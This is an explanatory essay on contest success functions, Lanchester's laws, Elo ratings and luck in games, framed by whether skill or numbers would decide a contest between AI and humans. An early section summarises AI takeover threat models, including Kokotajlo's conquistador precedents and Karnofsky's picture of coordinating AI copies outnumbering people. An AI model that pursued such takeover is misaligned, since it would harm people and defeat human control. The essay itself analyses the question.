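# Contest success functions and Lanchester's laws as models of skill versus numbers

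## The question of skill against numbers, and the terms it needs

Contest success functions and Lanchester's laws are two families of mathematical models of conflict. A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's resources or effort into its probability of winning. Economists developed it to study lobbying and other competitions for a prize. Lanchester's laws come from military operations research, the use of mathematics on military problems, and describe how quickly two forces destroy each other. Both kinds of model can help answer which side wins, and how surely, when one is somewhat more capable and the other has several times the resources.

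Which side is more likely to win and how likely it is to win are separate questions. The two families of models differ most on the second, since having three times the resources might mean three chances in four of winning, or winning every time. Resources are whatever a side can have more of, such as soldiers, ships, money or computers. Effectiveness is how much one unit of resource achieves in the contest, and it represents skill or quality in the models.

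### Why people ask it about AI

Some writers on AI think that a modest lead in intelligence could give an AI system decisive power. Others expect the people and organisations with the money, machines and numbers to hold such a system back. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, makes a careful case for the first view from three European conquests of the early sixteenth century. In each, a force of between about 170 and 1,000 Europeans set out against far richer and more populous states, with technology and cunning that were "better but not that much better". He claims only that such conquests happen occasionally, and grants that they prove nothing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the second view in *AI as Normal Technology*. In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability and power, and expect control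 to stay mainly with people and organisations even in a world with advanced AI.

The conquests are less clean a case of skill beating numbers than they look. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, by Kokotajlo's reckoning a thousandth of the troops of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. For the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Most of the numerical gap had closed before the decisive battle, and alliances had closed it. Kokotajlo credits diplomacy with much of the success, and for that reason pictures an AI takeover as a struggle between people with AI advisers and people without them. (Disease is the usual objection. He added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories, and he notes that plague played no part in the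 Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean.)

One claim is that skill can beat numbers in a given fight, and another is that skill can help a side recruit greater numbers before the fight begins. Both families of models, in their basic forms, take the numbers as fixed, so we can use them to test the first claim but barely the second.

An AI would not necessarily be the outnumbered side. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts by assuming AI systems no more capable than people. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever could afford to train one could afford to run a great many copies. Karnofsky worries that these copies could come to outnumber humans and have more resources. In that scenario, the AIs would need to coordinate, but they would not need to be more skilled than humans.

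RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines an economic version of the dispute that plays out over time, over when an early lead in artificial general intelligence turns into lasting dominance. One view is that rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away. A companion post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples of leads that wore away like this. The opposing view is that a leader in AI might be able to use each gain to make another. A model of one battle cannot settle this dispute, but a model of a series of battles can show what would have to be true for each view to hold.

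### Where the two families come from

The military family of models dates from the first months of the First World War. *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) collects articles that Lanchester, an English engineer, published in the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. He wanted to know why commanders prize concentration of force. His models start from the number of units on each side and the "fighting value" of each unit, his term for effectiveness. They give each side's rate of attrition, meaning the rate at which it loses units during the fight, and the two rates determine the winner and the number of survivors. The models have no random element, so the stronger side always wins.

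Which side is stronger depends on how the sides fight. Under the linear law, which applies to hand-to-hand combat and unaimed fire, fighting power is effectiveness times number. Under the square law, which applies to aimed fire at a distance, it is effectiveness times number squared, so doubling a force quadruples its power. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, calls this "n-square Law" the best-remembered result of the book.

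Osipov (1915), a Russian writer, reached the same equations as Lanchester within a year. He published them in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, which appeared in five parts in a military journal between June and October. His English translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, judge that he knew nothing of Lanchester's articles. They could not identify him or find his full first name. Osipov was in some ways more thorough than Lanchester: he published explicit solutions to the equations, checked them against historical battles, and estimated effectiveness from the records, equating one cannon with about 100 infantrymen. Two American naval officers had developed similar ideas earlier. Jehu Chase worked his out in a 1902 staff paper that stayed classified until 1972, and Bradley Fiske published a version in 1905 that proceeds in discrete steps.

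The economic family grew out of work on rent-seeking, not war. Rent-seeking is spending to win a privilege, such as a monopoly or a tariff, instead of spending to produce something. Buzila (2018), in *The Emergence of the Tullock-Contest*, traces the work from attempts in the 1950s to measure the waste that monopolies cause, through papers by the economists Gordon Tullock in 1967 and Anne Krueger in 1974, to the contest formula in Tullock's papers of 1975 and 1980. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, illustrates the formula with an election in which two parties buy advertising. Each party's chance of taking office equals its share of all the advertising bought, so a party that buys three quarters of it has a three-quarters chance of winning. That party might still lose, whereas the stronger army always wins in Lanchester's equations.

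Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same reasoning covers military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. A contest success function's output can be each side's probability of winning or, when the prize is divisible, its share of the prize. Hirshleifer also distinguished two forms of the function. In the ratio form, which is Tullock's, the output depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources, and an exponent m sets how strongly that ratio matters. Hirshleifer called m the "mass effect parameter", but a plainer name is decisiveness, because a higher m makes the better-resourced side more likely to win. The difference form is a logistic curve that depends only on the difference between the two sides' resources.

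Skill is almost absent from that paper. Hirshleifer assumes that both sides' resources are equally effective. He remarks that each side's resources could be multiplied by an effectiveness coefficient, but leaves this out as a straightforward extension. In a footnote he also connects the two families. As decisiveness grows without limit, the ratio form becomes a step function, in which a side's chance of winning is zero when its forces, adjusted for effectiveness, are smaller than the enemy's and one when they are larger. The winner is then certain, as in Lanchester's model. The two families therefore differ mainly in how much they leave to chance, and less in what they count.

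### Measuring skill by results: Bradley-Terry strength and Elo ratings

Neither family explains how to find out how skilled a player is. Chess organisations and AI researchers infer it from results, and Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out the two standard scales in a study of game-playing AI. A player's Bradley-Terry strength is a positive number, chosen so that

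chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength).

An Elo rating is the same number on a logarithmic scale. It is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has about 1.78 times the strength (the fourth root of ten, because 100 is a quarter of 400) and an expected score of 1.78 / 2.78, or 64%. This is not strictly the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, about 91%. The forecast depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change it.

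The Bradley-Terry formula is the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1 and strengths in place of resources, so numbers and skill can be put on one scale. If decisiveness is 1 and nothing else differs, tripling a side's resources has the same effect as tripling its strength, which is a gain of 191 Elo points.

Ratings have limits as a measure of skill. They combine a player's skill and resources, so a chess program gets a higher rating when it runs on faster hardware. A single number per player also can't represent cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

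### The break-even ratio, and one example to carry through

The break-even ratio is how many times larger the less effective side must be to have an even chance of winning. In a model without chance, such as Lanchester's, it is the ratio at which the two sides wipe each other out.

In an early example, Lanchester worked out how many machine-gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen if each gunner does as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. The square law gives 1,000 divided by the square root of 16, which is 250. Dividing by 16 itself would give about 63, but this ignores that the enemy can now aim at one gunner all the fire that would have been spread over four riflemen. Each gunner lasts a quarter as long but works sixteen times as fast while alive, and so does the work of four riflemen. An effectiveness of 16 therefore gives a break-even ratio of only 4. If the enemy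 shells an area instead of aiming at individuals, a gunner is worth nearly sixteen riflemen.

A much smaller lead is closer to what the AI dispute is about. Suppose side A has 100 units, side B has 300, and each of A's units is 10% more effective than each of B's. A's break-even ratio is 1.1 under the linear law and the square root of 1.1, about 1.05, under the square law. B outnumbers A by 3 to 1, far above both ratios, so A is certain to lose in Lanchester's models. To match B, A would need units three times as effective as B's under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law.

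The ratio form also makes B the favourite, but it doesn't make B's win certain. With a decisiveness of 1, A wins with probability 1.1 / (1.1 + 3), or 27%. A would have a 25% chance with equal skill, so nearly all of its chance of winning comes from the randomness built into the formula rather than from its extra skill. On the Elo scale, A's quality is worth 17 points and B's numbers are worth 191.

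"10% more effective" means different things in different models, which causes a good deal of confusion. In Lanchester's equations it means that each unit destroys enemies 10% faster. If A's units are also 10% harder to destroy, the two gains multiply and A's effectiveness is 1.21. In the ratio form, the effect depends on where the coefficient goes. If it multiplies resources before the exponent is applied, the break-even ratio is 1.1 whatever the decisiveness. If it is applied after the exponent, and the decisiveness is 2, the ratio is 1.05, as in the square law. In the difference form, 10% on 100 units is a margin of 10 units and 10% on 1,000 is a margin of 100, so the same percentage gives a larger advantage in a bigger contest. A Bradley-Terry strength 10% above the opponent's means winning about 52% of games. A player who wins 55 games in 100 and loses 45 might also speak of a 10% edge,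 but has 22% more strength than the opponent. A 10% higher score on a test of ability can't be translated into any of these measures until someone has measured how scores affect results.

Lanchester thought that rates of fire and accuracy suited his equations, but that training and morale did not. Using "effectiveness" to stand for skill in general therefore extends the term further than he was willing to.

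Even a complete record of a fight does not settle how many opponents the winners could have matched, because the answer depends on the law applied to it. Osipov's translators quote a calculation by Tolstoy, who treated the force of an army as its mass multiplied by its spirit. In it, ten men fight fifteen, kill or capture all of them, and lose four. Tolstoy reasoned that four men were therefore equal to fifteen, so each of the ten was worth 3.75 of the enemy. This is the linear law, under which the ten could have fought 37 such opponents nearly to a draw. Under the square law, the same result makes each man worth about 3.5 of the enemy, a similar figure, but the ten would have been evenly matched against about 19.

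## Contest success functions: from resources to a probability of winning

In the ratio form, which is Tullock's formula, side 1's chance of winning is

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where C1 and C2 are the two sides' resources and m is the decisiveness. The effect of m is easier to see in the odds. Dividing side 1's chance by side 2's gives

p1 / p2 = (C1 / C2)^m

so the odds are the ratio of resources raised to the power m. Equal resources give an even chance whatever m is. Away from equality, m makes a great deal of difference:

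| Decisiveness (m) | Chance with 10% more resources | Chance with three times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 75% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 99.2% | above 99.999% |

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a survey of these formulas, treats m as a measure of how noisy a contest is. As m falls to zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which resources make no difference. As m grows without limit, the larger side always wins, as in Lanchester's equations. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the highest bidder takes the prize. This limit fits many contests poorly. Rivals in a market can split what they compete for, as *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out, and quality, reputation and earlier investment can matter as well as strength.

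Decisiveness also sets the returns to adding resources. When m is 1 or less, each extra unit adds less to a side's chance than the unit before it. When m is above 1, extra units at first add more and more, up to a turning point at

C1 / C2 = ((m − 1) / (m + 1))^(1/m)

where side 1's chance is (m − 1) / 2m. With m = 2, a side reaches the turning point when it has 58% of its opponent's resources and a 25% chance of winning.

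### The difference form

Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, is

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

where k plays the part of m. The odds are exp(k(C1 − C2)), so each extra unit multiplies them by the same factor, about 1.02 when k is 0.02.

One of Hirshleifer's two complaints about the ratio form was that a side which commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. Countries sometimes surrender without a fight, and they can expect to keep something, because a conqueror finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils even when nobody resists. The difference form with k = 0.02 gives a side with no resources 12% against an opponent with 100 units. This is reasonable if p1 is a share of the prize, but much less so if p1 is the chance of winning a battle, since an army with no soldiers would not win 12% of its battles.

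He also objected that in the ratio form the turning point, where returns stop rising, comes before the two sides are equal. In war, he argued, a side gains most when its force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so returns should rise until the sides are equal, as they do in the difference form. He cited T. N. Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War, whose turning points are generally close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small gap to the better performance of German units.

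This second complaint is weaker than it looks. At m = 10, the ratio form rises most steeply when a side has 98% of its opponent's resources, and few battle records are precise enough to distinguish that from equality. The complaint also depends on measuring changes in resources in units. If we measure them in percentages instead, the ratio form rises most steeply at equality for every value of m.

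Both curves flatten once a side is well ahead. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy found that a superiority in combat power of more than 3 or 4 to 1 rarely brought further benefit, and that defenders gained nothing from a superiority beyond 2 to 1. The ratio form with m = 1 flattens more slowly: doubling a 4 to 1 advantage to 8 to 1 raises the chance of winning from 80% to 89%. The comparison is loose, because Dupuy measured casualties, ground gained and missions accomplished.

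Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He thought the difference form would suit fights in which the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

### What happens when both sides grow

The two forms differ most in how they treat the scale of a contest. In the ratio form with m = 1, a side with 110 units against 100 has a 52% chance of winning, and so does a side with 1,100 against 1,000. In the difference form with k = 0.02, the chances are 55% and 88%.

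Choosing k so that the ratio and difference forms agree about a contest of one size does not make them agree about other sizes. If A has 100 units, B has 300 and their skill is equal, the ratio form with m = 1 gives A a 25% chance of winning, and so does the difference form with k set to about 0.0055. If both forces are ten times larger, the ratio form still gives A 25%, but the difference form gives it one chance in 59,050. If both original forces are divided by ten instead, the ratio form again gives A 25%, while the difference form gives it 47%.

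Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, acknowledged that the difference form gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same chance of winning as 3 against 2, which some might think a fatal objection. He wrote that any reasonable allowance for randomness would give the weaker side a better chance in the larger fight.

If each soldier's luck is independent, a 10% lead becomes safer as armies grow, because luck partly averages out in a large force, while a lead of ten soldiers becomes less safe. The ratio form wrongly keeps the odds constant in the first case, and the difference form does so in the second. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) builds a family of functions that includes both forms and the cases between them. Its extra parameter, the elasticity of augmentation, describes how fast the gap between two sides must grow, as both get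 larger, to keep the odds the same. The gap need not grow at all in the difference form, and must grow in proportion to the forces in the ratio form. A formula based on the difference between the square roots of the two forces is halfway between these. If it gives 110 soldiers a 55% chance against 100, it gives 1,100 a 65% chance against 1,000.

In an earlier working paper, *Contest Success Functions*, Hwang (2009) found no consensus on which form was better and warned that switching forms could drastically change a conflict model's results.

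### The axioms behind the formulas

Critics call the contest success function a black box. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) concede that there is no obvious reason why wars and sports should both follow Tullock's formula. Economists have responded partly by deriving the formulas from assumptions about random noise and partly by deriving them from axioms, which are general requirements that people can accept or reject one at a time.

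Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, was the first to take an axiomatic approach. His key axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, states that the outcome between two contestants depends only on their own efforts. He also used a consistency axiom, which states that removing some contestants leaves the chances of the others in the same proportion. Together with some milder conditions, these axioms imply that each contestant has an impact, f(C), that depends on its own resources, and that its chance of winning is its share of the total impact.

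This means that if A is three times as likely as B to win a duel, A must still be three times as likely as B to come first when C and D join in. That looks false when a third party hurts one rival more than the other. A new political party that draws most of its votes from A changes the odds between A and B, and so does a neighbour who attacks only A. The axioms also rule out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and which a single rating per player cannot represent.

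The shape of f depends on which axiom is added next. Scale invariance requires that multiplying everyone's resources by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. A contest of tC against t must then have the same odds as a contest of C against 1, so f(tC) / f(t) = f(C) / f(1) for every t and C. The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this are powers, f(C) = aC^m, which give the ratio form. Translation invariance requires instead that adding the same amount to everyone's resources leaves the chances unchanged. Similar reasoning then leads to exponentials, f(C) = exp(kC), which give the difference form.

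Scale invariance implies that a skirmish and a war have the same odds if the proportions are the same. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages count it as an advantage that the odds then don't depend on whether we count soldiers or battalions, but the difference form can also handle a change of units, as long as k changes with them. Translation invariance has a stranger consequence. If armies of 100 and 300 each receive 10,000 reinforcements, their odds stay the same, although the ratio of their sizes is now close to 1. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives the functions that satisfy a mixture of the two axioms, so we don't have to accept either in full.

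Yu (2026) notes in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that these proofs need at least three contestants. A war between two sides has no third party, so independence of irrelevant alternatives rules nothing out. Scale invariance alone still makes the outcome depend on the ratio of forces, but Tullock's formula is not the only one that satisfies it. A normal curve in the logarithm of C1/C2 also does, and no value of m reproduces that curve. The axioms therefore support the ratio form better for tournaments and elections than for two-sided fights, where people most often ask about skill and numbers.

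Cubel and Sanchez-Pages reject the consistency axiom because it forces a contestant with no chance in the full contest to have no chance against any single opponent who has one. A team that cannot win a tournament can still win a match. In their replacement, the natural logarithm of the odds between two contestants equals the difference between their chances of winning the whole contest. With two sides, the resulting formula is

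p1 = 1/2 + 1/2 (h1(C1) − h2(C2))

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, where h1 and h2 are the impacts of the two sides' resources. A large enough lead makes victory certain, which no lead does in Hirshleifer's version. If impact is proportional to resources, only the difference in resources matters. If impact is logarithmic, only their ratio matters, so a formula built on differences can still be scale invariant.

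Under their axiom, the logarithm of the odds between two contestants cannot exceed 1, because two chances of winning cannot differ by more than 1. The favourite can therefore win at most 73% of matches between them, but strong teams often do better than that against weak ones. The axiom covers only contestants with some chance of winning overall, however, and Cubel and Sanchez-Pages argue that a much weaker contestant would have none.

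Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also point out two problems in applying such axioms to groups. If every soldier on both sides gets the same improvement in equipment, the larger army gains more in total, but translation invariance, applied soldier by soldier, leaves the odds unchanged. They call this an implicit bias against big groups, and correct it by requiring instead that the odds stay the same when each group's total rises by the same amount. The second problem is the assumption that only a group's total effort matters. This is natural for money but doubtful for people, since ten people who demonstrate for 100 hours each put in as many hours as 1,000 people who demonstrate for one, but may not have the same effect.

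Yu applies scale invariance only to the influence that a contestant gains through effort. This allows head starts, meaning some chance of winning before any effort, and gives an impact of b + aC^m, where b is the head start. In Yu's example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a head start of 1. The first has a chance of 3/6, which rises to 5/9 if everyone doubles their effort. The idle contestant's chance falls from 1/6 to 1/9 but stays above zero, so head starts answer Hirshleifer's complaint about surrender without requiring the difference form. The older axioms exclude head starts because they treat an idle contestant as absent, but a country with no army could plausibly still have some chance of winning if its border is mountainous.

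All of these versions produce a winner every time. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that allows draws by adding a constant to the denominator. If the constant is 100 and m is 1, forces of 100 and 300 draw 20% of the time, but forces of 1,000 and 3,000 draw only about 2%. Large armies have fought to a draw often enough to make that pattern doubtful.

### Where the skill term goes

Skaperdas's formulas also satisfy an axiom of anonymity, which means that if two contestants swapped efforts, they would swap chances of winning. The axiom fails when the contestants differ in skill. Riis and Clark (1997) extended Skaperdas's paper in *Contest success functions*, dropping anonymity and deriving an "unfair" version of the ratio form, in which each side's impact is aC^m. Someone who thinks of skill as making each unit count for more would put the multiplier a inside the power instead, as (aC)^m.

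The choice changes the break-even ratio. If only side 1 has a multiplier, the sides are even with the multiplier inside when aC1 = C2, so the break-even ratio is a whatever the decisiveness. With the multiplier outside, they are even when aC1^m = C2^m, so the break-even ratio is a^(1/m). Here are both versions for A's 100 units against B's 300, with a 10% advantage in effectiveness for A:

| Decisiveness (m) | A's chance with equal skill | A's chance, skill inside | A's chance, skill outside | Break-even ratio, inside | Break-even ratio, outside |
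|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 37.7% | 38.8% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 25.0% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 1.10 | 1.05 |

A's skill adds at most about two percentage points to its chance of winning, while raising m from 0.5 to 2 lowers that chance by more than 25 points. A would need three times B's effectiveness for an even chance if skill is inside the power. If skill is outside, A would need 1.7 times B's effectiveness at m = 0.5 and nine times at m = 2.

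For any given m, the two versions are the same formula with skill on a different scale, since a multiplier of a inside has the same effect as a^m outside. No record of wins and losses could therefore distinguish them. Where the 10% belongs depends on how it was obtained. It belongs inside if it means that ten of A's units are as effective as eleven of B's, and outside if it comes from results between equal forces, where A wins 11 times for every 10 that B wins.

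Win rates at equal numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many opponents a side could take on. Suppose A wins three quarters of its fights against equal numbers, which is odds of 3 to 1. Its break-even ratio is 9 if m is 0.5, 3 if m is 1, and 1.7 if m is 2. At m = 10 it is only 1.12, because the contest is so decisive that a small edge wins most fights, and a slightly larger opponent cancels that edge.

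In the difference form, a multiplier on resources again gives a break-even ratio of a, but a multiplier on the odds offsets a fixed number of extra opposing units, ln(a)/k. With k = 0.02, a 10% advantage in the odds offsets about five extra opposing units, whether A has 100 units or 1,000.

Skill can also be modeled a third way, as Yu's head start, a bonus that does not grow with the force. With m = 1, a head start of 100 units raises A's chance of beating B from 25% to 40%, and so does doubling A's effectiveness. But if both forces grow tenfold, A's chance stays at 40% with doubled effectiveness and falls to 27% with the head start.

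## Chance, and the limit it sets on what skill can win

Side A's 27% chance of beating B's larger force comes almost entirely from luck. We can see what kind of luck by deriving the ratio form from a model in which each side's performance combines its resources with a random term, and the better performance wins.

### Where the randomness enters

Suppose first that the random term is added to resources. Side 1 then wins if C1 plus its noise exceeds C2 plus the other side's noise, so only the difference in resources matters. Jia and colleagues collect the standard results. Noise that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) gives the probit curve,

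p1 = Φ((C1 − C2) / (σ√2))

where σ is the standard deviation of each side's noise and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Noise that follows an extreme-value distribution, which is skewed towards occasional very good performances, gives the logit curve, which is Hirshleifer's difference form. A k of 0.02 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 64 units on each side.

The probit and logit curves give similar results when the two sides are close in strength. With noise of that size, 110 units beat 100 with probability 54.4% under the probit and 55.0% under the logit. But a side that is 500 units behind wins once in 22,000 contests under the logit and once in about 57 million under the probit. Nobody has records of enough battles to tell which figure is right, so an estimate of a very small chance of winning depends mostly on the noise distribution the modeller assumes.

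If the noise multiplies resources instead, the result depends on their ratio. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley showed in 1992 that exponentially distributed noise gives the ratio form with m = 1. Hao Jia later found a distribution that gives the ratio form for any m, and proved that no other independent noise does so when there are three or more contestants. With Jia's distribution, one standard deviation of luck, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplies a side's performance by 3.6 when m is 1, 1.9 when m is 2, and 1.14 when m is 10.

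Low decisiveness can therefore come from heavy noise or from diminishing returns. If performance is the square root of resources multiplied by exponential noise, the result is the ratio form with m = 0.5, the same as with constant returns and greater noise. Because both produce the same record of wins, telling them apart requires measuring performance itself.

Noise of this kind also affects a whole side at once, like bad weather or a commander's blunder, so it doesn't average out in a larger army. This is why the ratio form gives a skirmish and a war the same odds at the same force ratio. The same derivation can allow for draws if a side wins only when its performance is at least c times its opponent's. With c = 1.2 and m = 1, forces of 100 and 300 draw about 7% of the time, and so do forces of 1,000 and 3,000. In the version that adds a constant to the denominator, draws become less likely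 as both forces grow.

The randomness may also be only the contestants' ignorance. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Luis Corchón and Matthias Dahm in which an official awards a prize by multiplying side 1's effort by 1 − θ and side 2's by θ, then picking the larger result. The official knows θ, so the decision involves no luck, but the contestants know only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Side 1 wins whenever θ is below C1 / (C1 + C2), so its chance of winning, as the contestants see it, is again given by the ratio form with m = 1.

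### The highest draw wins

The ratio form with m = 1 arises even more simply if each side draws random numbers from the same distribution, one for each unit of resources, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a side's chance of winning is its share of the draws. A side with 100 draws against 300 wins 25% of the time, whatever the distribution. Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe used this model in 2003 for innovation tournaments, in which firms pay for parallel experiments and the firm with the best design wins the prize.

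Skill can enter this model in two ways. If each of A's draws is as good as the best of 1.1 ordinary draws, A's 100 draws are equivalent to 110, and its break-even ratio is 1.1. If A's draws are better on average, the gain depends on how many draws there are. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and A's average is half a standard deviation higher. With 400 draws in the contest, the best is typically about three standard deviations above the ordinary average, and each of A's draws is 4.6 times as likely as an ordinary one to get that far. With 40,000 draws, the best is typically more than four standard deviations above, and each of A's draws is more than seven times as likely to reach that level. A modest lead in average quality can therefore offset a large deficit in numbers when only the best result counts.

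A's chance is much lower if every result counts. If each unit's result is random and exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the side with the larger total wins, A's total is about 100, give or take 10, and B's is about 300, give or take 17. The gap of 200 is ten times its standard deviation, so A practically never wins. A's chance was 25% when only the best result counted, though the units and their luck may be the same in both cases. Battles usually depend more on the total than on the single best result. Even with random kills, the outcome of a large, lopsided battle is nearly as certain as Lanchester's equations make it.

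### Shallow curves and ceilings

A better player can lose often for two different reasons. The curve that turns skill into wins may be shallow, so that it takes a very large lead in skill to win almost always. Or there may be a ceiling, because some contests turn on luck that no skill can overcome. A simple formula for the ceiling is

p = e/2 + (1 − e) × (the logistic curve)

where e is the luck share. It is as if a coin toss settled a fraction e of the games and skill settled the rest in the usual way. With e = 0.2, the better side can never win more than 90% of the time, and the worse side never wins less than 10%.

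| Lead in Elo points | Ordinary Elo curve | Half as steep | Luck share of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 57% | 61% |
| 400 | 91% | 76% | 83% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% | 89% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

At a lead of 800 points, the shallow curve and the ceiling are almost indistinguishable. Only much more lopsided matches could tell them apart, and people seldom arrange such matches. The ceiling applies to numbers as well as to skill. If superior numbers can't raise the chance of winning above 90% either, a luck share helps whichever side is outmatched.

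Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a formula with both features to 15 sets of data. Their "depth of competition" measures the steepness of the curve as the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors, where a player one level up wins 73% of the time. In games, depth ran from 0.7 for tournament Scrabble to 1.8 for the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, with online chess at 1.2. Human hierarchies, such as the one formed by universities hiring each other's doctoral graduates, had depths of about 3.5 to 4.4. Among animals, depth ran from 6 for vervet monkeys to 101 for captive hyenas. Leaving luck aside, the better of a typical pair wins 77% of the time at a depth of 1.2 and 99.8% at a depth of 6.

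Jerdee and Newman found good evidence of a luck share above zero in many of the social hierarchies, including those of mice, but little in the games, even Scrabble, where players draw their tiles blind. Games mostly pair well-matched opponents, and when no player is far ahead, none comes near the ceiling on the chance of winning. Jerdee and Newman acknowledge that a high luck share and a low depth then fit the results about equally well, so the data don't show that sports lack a ceiling. The depths also describe the players as much as the game, since a chess tournament open only to masters would look shallow.

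The Heidelberg economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler measured chance differently, using over four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) summarises their study. They rated the players on an Elo scale and used the spread of the ratings to measure skill. The standard deviation was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker or skat. A chess player one standard deviation better than an opponent therefore wins about 73% of the time, and a poker player about 54%. To create a benchmark of half luck and half skill, they replaced every other chess game with a coin toss, which reduced the spread to 45 points. Poker and skat both fell below that benchmark, although German courts class skat as a game of skill and poker as a game of chance.

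The coin-toss benchmark has a luck share of 0.5, so even a far better player can win at most 75% of games. In the Heidelberg measure, this ceiling shows up only as a narrower spread of ratings. A shallow curve, where the chance of winning rises slowly with skill, would also narrow the spread. We therefore can't infer from a narrow spread in poker whether a far better player would win nearly every game.

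In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker*, Lambrecht (2020) applied the measure to two-player tournaments on the site PokerStars. In ordinary Texas Hold'em tournaments, where each player started with 1,500 chips, a player in the top 1% beat one in the bottom 1% in 67% of matches. In "hyper turbo" tournaments, where each player started with 500 chips and had less time to think, the top player won 54%. The cards and betting rules were the same, but the shorter matches left fewer decisions in which skill could affect the result. Lambrecht could not separate this effect from the effect of time pressure.

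### Repetition

A player who wins 55% of games wins a best-of-seven series 61% of the time. Over 101 games, the chance of winning the majority is about 84%, and over 1,001 it is above 99.9%. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the chance variation in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. The number of games a better player needs to be reliably ahead therefore rises with the inverse square of their edge over 50%. For a 95% chance of being ahead, a 55% player needs about 270 games and a 51% player about 6,800. A player with 10% more Bradley-Terry strength, who wins 52.4% of games, needs about 1,200.

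Repeating a contest also raises the ceiling on what skill can win. A side that can win at most 90% of single games can win up to 97% of best-of-three matches. For sides that are close to equal, a best-of-seven series of contests with m = 1 is about as decisive as a single contest with m = 2.2.

A longer series of fights helps the favourite, which may be the less skilled side. A's 27% chance of beating a side with three times its numbers falls to 9% in a best-of-seven series. An outnumbered side with slightly better units has a better chance in a single fight than in a long series on the same terms.

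These figures assume that luck is independent from round to round. If the uncertainty is instead about an official's fixed bias, as in Corchón and Dahm's model, the same side wins every round, so a side with a 25% chance of winning one round also has a 25% chance of winning the series.

### How many hands a poker edge takes to show

Poker players measure their edge in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Provost and colleagues work for a company that sells poker training, and its program, GTO Wizard AI, beat the earlier champion program Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 4.1, over 150,000 hands. If the 4.1 is one standard deviation, as such margins are elsewhere in the paper, the luck in a single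 hand has a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds, while the professional's edge is around 0.05 big blinds per hand.

With those numbers, the professional has a 54% chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands, 62% after 10,000 and 84% after 100,000. A 95% chance takes about 270,000 hands.

Matches between programs and people have had to be correspondingly long. In 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin significant at the 99.98% level. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes that match and studies how to stop such tests sooner. It builds on AIVAT, a method of removing luck from the score. At every deal, and every random choice by a player whose strategy is known, AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened, and subtracts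 the difference from the result. The corrections average zero, so they favour neither side. In 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents, measuring an agent's result to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands with raw scores as with corrected ones. That margin is still 20 times the strong professional's edge.

The correction lets an observer tell sooner which player is better, but it doesn't help that player win, because the chips still go to whoever was dealt the luckier cards.

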